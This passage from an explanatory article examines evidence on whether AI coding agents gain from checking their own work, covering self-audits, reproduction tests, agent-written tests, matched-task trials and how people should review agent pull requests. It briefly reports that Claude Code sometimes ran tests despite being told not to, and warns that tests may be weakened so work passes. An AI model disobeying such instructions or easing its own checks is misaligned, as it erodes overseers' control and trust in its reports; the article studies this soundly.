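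In the self-verification runs, the agent submitted a patch and then audited it up to three times. The audit prompt told the agent to assume the patch was wrong, to work out the correct result from the issue before looking at what the code returned, and to try to break the patch with unusual inputs. In 78% to 85% of the audits, the agent changed no code.

| Method | Issues solved, of 500 | Agent steps |
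|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 | 41,332 |
| One patch with up to three audits | 184 | 189,371 |
| Eight attempts | 234 | 275,943 |
| Search that runs a test on patched and reverted code | 264 | 132,697 |
| The same search without the reverted run | 237 | About 158,000 |

The audits took 4.6 times as many steps as a single attempt and solved five fewer issues, a gap that could easily be chance.

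The more successful method starts with a reproduction, a short test that should trigger the reported bug. The software around the agent runs it on the patched code, takes the patch out, and runs it again. For the booking form, there are three useful cases:

- **The test fails without the patch and passes with it.** The form rejected 29 February 2028 before and accepts it now, so the patch changed the behaviour in question. This scores 1.0, or 1.2 if the project's existing tests also pass and the reproduction ran the edited lines. Either score is enough to stop the search.
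- **The test passes both times.** It may have booked 28 February, which always worked. It never triggered the bug, so the patch scores 0 and the search abandons that part of the code.
- **The test passes with the patch, but the other run gives no verdict.** The patch scores only 0.3.

This automates the rule that a programmer should see a test fail before trusting it. As when a programmer does this by hand, a faulty repair can still pass the test.

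The full search also tried up to eight combinations of location and approach, so comparing it with eight plain attempts doesn't isolate the effect of the check. The last row of the table isolates it by leaving out the reverted run. That version solved 237 issues, hardly more than the eight attempts and 27 fewer than the full search. The 27-issue difference is promising but not conclusive (p is about 0.09 if the two runs count as separate samples).

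Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model to write tests that reject faulty patches. Before training, its typical test contained no assertions and so couldn't reject anything; afterwards it contained 11. On 270 issues kept out of training, the original model still wrote the repairs, and the trained model replaced it only for checking them. The share of issues solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%, a factor of 1.14.

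### When the agent writes its own tests

Stronger models also write tests that can't fail. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted what agent-written tests contained on SWE-bench Verified. On the issues it solved with the help of new test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and five assertions. A printed value may help the agent, but the agent has to notice when it is wrong.

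They then changed the instructions for four models and ran all 500 issues again:

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved, before and after | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359, 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371, 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317, 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
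| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300, 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

None of the changes in issues solved was statistically significant. The tests may still help, because the results for Kimi allow for a real loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. All the agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out code with quick commands, so the experiment measured the value of writing new test files, not of checking in general.

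Lin and colleagues restricted their agents much more, making them fix bugs without running the project's code, and still found a difference of only 1.25 points. When Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 could run code, it used 2.3 to 2.6 times as many tokens and took about twice as long. For Codex with GPT-5.2, running code increased token use by 1% to 16%.

One weakness was that Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests despite being told not to. Lin and colleagues therefore reran it on 100 of the bugs with the test commands blocked. It fixed 63, compared with 67 when it could run any command.

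A likely reason for these small gains is that agents write weak tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write test suites from the specifications of 165 open-source applications, then ran the suites on versions of the applications that each broke one requirement. Even the strongest agent's suites caught just over half of these faults. Giving the agents a working copy of the application didn't help, because the suites were often too small and missed the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a fault. An agent's own mistakes are probably harder to catch than planted ones, because the agent can repeat them in its tests.

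A model trained to write tests does somewhat better. In *ExecCritic* (2026), revising patches against such a model's tests raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved from 67.6% to 70.9%. When the model revising the patches had itself been trained on feedback from correct tests, the share rose from 68.3% to 72.6%.

A poor tester can also do harm. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes web projects in which the model Qwen3.5 both wrote and tested the code. It mistook working code for broken code, tried to repair it, and used up its feedback allowance before reaching the real defects.

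### When the verdict comes from outside

Feedback may matter more when the agent can learn little without running anything. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents had 300 tasks that involved using two specialised analysis tools to write programs that search other code for a particular flaw. In one version, the build and analysis commands returned only a neutral acknowledgement, so the agents couldn't tell whether their programs compiled. The pass rate was substantially lower than with the full set-up, and false alarms rose from 2 of 78 saved alerts to 16 of 64.

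The comparison can't show the effect of feedback alone, because the runs with the full set-up were older and also differed in context window size and in how the tools were isolated.

Existing tests can also reduce damage to code that already works. *TDAD* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-Coder 30B broke 562 previously passing tests while working on 100 issues. With a tool that listed the existing tests each change might affect, the agent broke 155, fewer by a factor of 3.6. One bad edit can break dozens of tests, so the number of bad edits may not have fallen by the same factor.

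Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much it helps a model to learn only that its work failed. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation and built on whatever the previous one had left behind. In one version, hidden tests ran after every request. If they failed, the agent was told that verification had failed, but not which test, and had one chance to repair the work.

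On average, the message raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59%, with gains for individual models ranging from 1 to 22 points. The effect on repairs was proportionally much larger. Agents repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request with the message, compared with 8% to 30% without it. Each model's repair rate rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.5. It would be accurate to report either that feedback made the agents two to three times better at repairing their mistakes or that it increased the number of completed chains by a sixth.

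The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain and raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point by 3 to 9 percentage points. For the two models that Cuadron and Gupta tested with more specific feedback, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds.

The agents couldn't reliably determine whether code was correct. Their own tests barely reduced the chance of a missed mistake, and the models' judgments of finished code were right only 53% of the time.

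### How Cherny's factor compares

The next table shows the main results on the same two scales. The models and tasks vary between rows, so small differences mean little. The second row combines all four models and compares the instructions that favoured new test files with those that didn't.

| What the agent gained | Success without it | Success with it | Factor in successes | Factor by which failures fell |
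|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of its own patch (Mohsin and colleagues) | 37.8% | 36.8% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| More test files of its own (Chen and colleagues) | 66.3% | 67.1% | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Permission to run code (Lin and colleagues) | 68.5% | 69.75% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Tests by a trained model (*ExecCritic*) | 67.6% | 70.9% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| A second run on the reverted code (Mohsin and colleagues) | 47.4% | 52.8% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
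| A "failed" message from hidden tests (Cuadron and Gupta) | 51% | 59% | 1.16 | 1.20 |

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what the agent's work is checked against. When the agent decides what counts as correct, the check often relies on the same assumptions as the work. Checking against the old code, a hidden test or a compiler can reveal errors in those assumptions. The starting success rate also matters, because in four of the six rows it is above 50% and can't double.

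"2-3x" therefore looks much too high as a general claim about the share of bugs an agent fixes. It is more believable for the number of corrections a person has to make, and perhaps for work whose result the agent can't see without checking. Cherny's own example may be that kind of work, since Claude can't tell from the code alone how a finished page will look. But Claude also decides whether the page is good enough, and none of these experiments tested that kind of loop.

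### Why comparing two teams is not enough

In June, Cherny suggested that companies use "shootouts" to judge the value of Claude Code. As Lichtenberg reports, one team would get Claude Code and another would not, and the company would compare their speed, security and polish. This would test the tool as a whole. To test how much checking helps, both teams would need Claude Code, but only one team's Claude would have a way to verify its work.

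Even then, the teams would differ in their people, code and tasks. Comparing a hundred pull requests from each wouldn't show whether one team had a better test suite or an easier quarter. Anyone judging polish would also know which team had the check, which could influence their judgment. Speed is also easy to mismeasure. Anthropic said that its eightfold increase in code output almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures volume.

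Agents allow a fairer comparison than programmers, who can't approach a task afresh once they have solved it. A new session can attempt the same task as if for the first time.

### A trial with matched tasks

The hotel's programmers could test a new end-to-end check of the booking site like this:

1. **Choose finished changes from the project's history.** Include bug fixes and new features in roughly their usual proportions, and choose them before seeing how the agent does.
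2. **Hold back the tests that came with each change.** Give the agent a copy of the project from before the change, without the later history, where it could find the answer. A person should confirm that the request asks for everything the hidden tests require.
3. **Run every task twice, in fresh sessions.** Use the same model, instructions and spending limit, and make the new check available in only one of the two. Block it in the other, because an agent may run a check despite an instruction not to.
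4. **Add a third run that controls for effort.** Ask Claude to reread and revise its work without the new check, using about as many tokens as the run that had it.
5. **Judge all the results with the hidden tests.** Record tokens and time too, and have someone who doesn't know which run is which look at a sample.

The agent must never see the tests used to score its work. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents that used the tests they were given got nearly full marks, but some hadn't used the library they were told to use.

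Changing only one thing at a time also helps. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) adds single pieces of correct information to the agent's prompt, such as the command that runs the existing tests, and records both success and cost.

Suppose the first two runs of 60 tasks give these invented results:

| | Solved without the check | Not solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with the check** | 42 | 9 |
| **Not solved with it** | 3 | 6 |

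Successes rise from 45 tasks to 51, or from 75% to 85%, and failures fall from 15 to 9. Only the 12 tasks with different outcomes provide evidence of a difference between the two versions: nine succeeded only with the check, and three only without it. If the check made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. With 120 tasks and the same proportions, that figure would fall to about 2%.

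Running each task several times also helps, because agents vary a lot between runs. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues under each of Chen and colleagues' two instructions, but each set included 27 issues that it failed to solve under the other instruction.

Old tasks can't show what happens in review or after release. For that, the team can take new tasks for a few months and decide at random which ones get the check. It should count each task in the group it was assigned to, even if the agent ignored the check. Anthropic suggests three measures, each of which can mislead:

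- **First-pass CI success.** If the agent's check runs the same tests as CI, a rise shows only that the agent used it, not that it found anything CI would have missed.
- **Review time per pull request.** This should fall if reviewers find fewer mistakes, but it also falls if they see a passing check and read less carefully.
- **Change failure rate**, the share of released changes that cause a problem. This comes closest to what the hotel cares about, but such failures are rare. If 5% of changes fail and the check halves that, the team would need about 900 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

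A small team won't have that many changes. It can use the hidden tests for the comparison and examine each post-release failure to see whether the check ran and whether it could have caught the fault.

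## What a person still has to check

Even if the hotel knows that a check improves Claude's work on average, somebody still has to decide whether to accept the pull request Claude opened this morning.

### What a passing check leaves open

When `make check` passes, the program has done what the tests require on the inputs they contain. For example, the booking form accepts 29 February 2028 and rejects 29 February 2027. A person still has to answer several questions that the tests don't cover.

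A person still has to check whether the hotel asked for the right thing. If the hotel closes for repairs every February but the request doesn't mention it, a booking form can handle dates correctly, pass every test based on the request, and still let guests book rooms that aren't available.

The design may also make the code harder to change later. If Claude copies the date rules into three pages, all three will work today, but whoever changes the rules next year will have to find every copy.

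A person also has to check security separately, since most of the working programs in Compagna's experiment failed the security tests. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) lists bugs that Claude's own review missed. One let a user read another user's files by disguising the slashes in a file path.

Claude Code's checks can pass whether it has changed a button's colour or a refund calculation, but a mistake in the refund calculation would cost far more.

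Anthropic's course material tells reviewers to focus on whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, wants lawyers to decide on legal risk and specialists to review security-sensitive code. Product managers and designers contribute product sense and taste.

### Accepting or rejecting a change

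1. **Read the request beside the pass condition.** Look for anything the hotel asked for that no check covers. If it wanted date rules that its other programs could use, and `make check` tests only the booking page, ask Claude for a check that calls the rules from another program.

2. **Inspect changes to the tests before the code.** A pass means little if the tests have become easier. This command shows what the branch changed in the tests, the test commands and the CI settings:

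   ```bash
   git diff main...HEAD -- tests/ package.json .github/
   ```

A person still has to check that every deleted case, skipped test and altered answer has a reason that comes from the request. They also have to identify what mistake would make each new test fail.

3. **Look at the raw output.** Open the CI run instead of relying on Claude's summary. Confirm that it tested the latest commit and that the number of tests hasn't dropped without explanation.

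4. **Try one case the agent didn't have.** Write down the right answer first, so that a plausible result can't change your mind. For the booking form, 29 February 2100 is a good choice, since any calendar will confirm that the date doesn't exist. An ordinary date would be useless here, because a form that accepts too many dates goes wrong only on dates that don't exist. Choosing well takes knowledge of the field, which is also why Dogan advised people to test agents where they are experts.

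5. **Decide how much of the code to read.** This depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily the hotel could undo it.

If a step turns up a problem, the reviewer can send the change back with the evidence, such as the date that failed. That case can then be added to the test suite, and the next review will need a new one. If the change is too big to follow, the reviewer can ask Claude to split it.

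### Matching the review to the possible harm

Some changes deserve more careful reading than others, depending on how much a fault would cost. As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose 3% of changes contain a serious fault, and half an hour of careful reading costs £30 and finds 60% of those faults. Reading then prevents a serious fault in 1.8% of changes, so it pays for itself if the average fault would cost more than about £1,670. A clumsy sentence on a help page won't cost that much, but refunding a few hundred guests twice could.

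For the hotel, the levels might look like this:

| Change | Worst likely result | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a help page | Confusion until someone corrects it | Reads the page |
| Date rules | Wrong bookings that staff can fix | Follows steps 1 to 4 and reads the date code |
| Refunds | Money paid out twice | Reads every changed line and tries a refund in which the payment service times out |
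| Deleting old guest records | Permanent loss of data | Gets a second person's approval, tries it on a copy and confirms that the backup works |

According to Wang, the Claude Code team uses a classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, to decide whether each change needs approval from no person, one or two. Changes to billing, the automatic updater and the CI files always need a person's approval, paddo reports, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) describes a similar system that predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident and sends changes that fail its checks to a human reviewer.

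The Claude Code team can let some changes through without human review, partly because it can undo them quickly. It puts new features behind switches, gives them to Anthropic's employees first and releases them gradually. A hotel that releases every change to all its customers at once should be more cautious.

### Whether somebody has to read the code

Osmani reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the Claude Code team's code. The main argument for this is the volume of changes. In the separate repository that holds most of Anthropic's code, the number of changes per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, and Wang says Claude Code is under similar pressure. Wang thinks it is better to ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it than to ask whether a human read the code. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person,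 who can be the author, as long as incidents and reverts (merged changes that the team later undoes) don't increase.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges doubled and the share fell by 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. The revert figure also leaves out faults that the team fixed with a further change and design problems that nobody has noticed yet. Anthropic released new models that summer too, so we can't tell from these figures what effect people reading less of the code had.

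Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, goes further and tells readers to stop reading code unless they work on systems where a failure would be disastrous. He sets the task and its constraints, agents produce evidence that the work is right, and another model examines the evidence. He then questions that model about exceptions and matters of judgement. He argues that people who read the code slow down their agents and themselves.

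One reason to read the code is to understand the system. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that programmers used to learn how their system fitted together by reading each other's changes. This happened without planning because reading code was faster than writing it, but with agents, writing is now faster. Wang agrees that building shared knowledge is one of code review's two jobs, along with finding faults.

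A team that stops reading the code has to learn how the program works some other way. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody has a complete mental model of the program. That was probably true of most large programs before agents, but each part usually had an author who understood it. Fung's team now asks Claude first instead of looking for the author. Thariq Shihipar, who is on the team, told Willison that its engineers sometimes also prepare an explanation for reviewers of complicated pull requests. Relying on Claude works as long as its explanation is right, but someone who has never read the code will find it hard to tell when it isn't.

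There is also evidence that Claude's approval isn't enough. paddo looked at 51 reviews in which another company's model examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. These numbers are rough because the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some of them may have entered the code between the two reviews. The second reviewer was also a model, so the result supports mixing models more than it supports having people read code.

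Bronsdon makes an exception for critical systems, and the Claude Code team requires human review for billing, so they disagree mostly about ordinary changes. Neither side has compared similar teams that do and don't read those changes. A team without Anthropic's layers of checks would be wise to keep reading them until it has evidence that its own checks catch what its reviewers catch, and then to stop in one area at a time. Even then, a hotel, for example, should have somebody who can explain how its refunds work without asking Claude.

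### What developers say about trust and checking

Two large surveys from 2025 asked developers about AI-generated code. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is based on October 2025 responses from 1,149 people who had used AI at work in the previous year.

| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Completely agree that they trust AI code to be functionally correct | 4% |
| Completely agree that they always check AI code before committing it | 48% |
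| Somewhat agree that they always check it | 27% |
| Agree that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable | 61% |
| Say that AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's | 38% |
| Say that it takes less effort | 27% |

Sonar's headline survey findings are that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code and that only 48% always check it. In both figures, any answer weaker than "completely agree" counts as a no. Someone who somewhat agrees that they always check probably checks most of the time, so the survey doesn't show that half of developers commit code without looking at it.

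The other survey comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) collected its answers in June and July 2025, and Google Cloud (2025) puts the number of respondents at nearly 5,000. In this survey, 30% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code. Sonar asked a different question, and its 96% also includes developers who trust the code somewhat.

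DORA also looked at what happens after developers finish the code. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the finding as faster delivery, often with less stability. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that the previous year's survey had linked AI to both slower and less stable delivery. By 2025, AI was no longer linked to slower delivery, but releases were still less reliable.

Google Cloud explains that more changes make software unstable unless the team has strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback. This supports Cherny's advice at the company level. However, its survey compared existing teams instead of giving some of them better tests, and teams with good tests probably do other things well too.

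Both surveys rely on self-reports and predate Cherny's thread and the models of 2026. Only 25% of Sonar's respondents regularly used agents, which means many were describing code suggested by a chatbot or an autocomplete tool. Sonar sells code-checking software and recruited some respondents from its own user community, whose members may care more about checking than most developers do.

Newer surveys suggest that correcting AI's work still takes a lot of time. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell...* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who save at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026) discusses a DORA report from May 2026 that describes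 a dip in productivity in the first one to three months after a company adopts AI. The report also warns that AI magnifies the problems of companies with weak reviews.

### Evidence that a person can judge

If people are going to read less code, they need something else to judge. In August 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues at four American universities argued in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that their field concentrates on what agents can do alone and neglects users, who struggle to direct the agents and to tell whether the result is right.

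According to earlier studies cited in the paper, people verify code by running tests, reading the code, tracing what it does as it runs and questioning the agent. Experienced programmers tend to inspect the details, while beginners rely more on explanations and on what they can see the program do. Less experienced developers report both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing an agent's work. Agents make reviewing harder by writing too much. On SWE-bench Verified, their patches are consistently longer than the reference solutions.

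Developers rarely write tests before they give an agent a task, so the agent usually writes the tests along with the code. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that this moves the user's work instead of reducing it, because the user now has to check the tests as well as the code. They still value tests that state a requirement once and save people from checking it repeatedly.

They propose that agents should choose evidence to suit the task and the person. For a web page, that would be a preview. For a program that processes data, it could be a short summary of the main decisions, such as how the program handles missing values. For the booking form, Claude could list which dates around the end of February the form accepts and rejects over several years. A hotel manager who can't program could find a mistake in that list within a minute.

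The paper is a position paper and has no experiment showing that people judge more accurately with such evidence. An agent's summary can contain the same misunderstanding as its code, so the list of dates should come from running the form. The researchers ask how much an agent can show people before the effort of taking it in makes their judgement worse.

They also suggest measuring progress by recording how often a person's verdict on the agent's work agrees with the truth. If the measure is simple accuracy, someone who checks nothing can score higher than someone who catches most of the faults. Suppose 90 of 100 changes are right. A person who accepts everything is correct 90% of the time, while a person who catches 8 of the 10 faulty changes but wrongly rejects 9 good ones is correct 89% of the time. It would be better to count missed faults and wrongly rejected changes separately, and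 to record how long each decision took.
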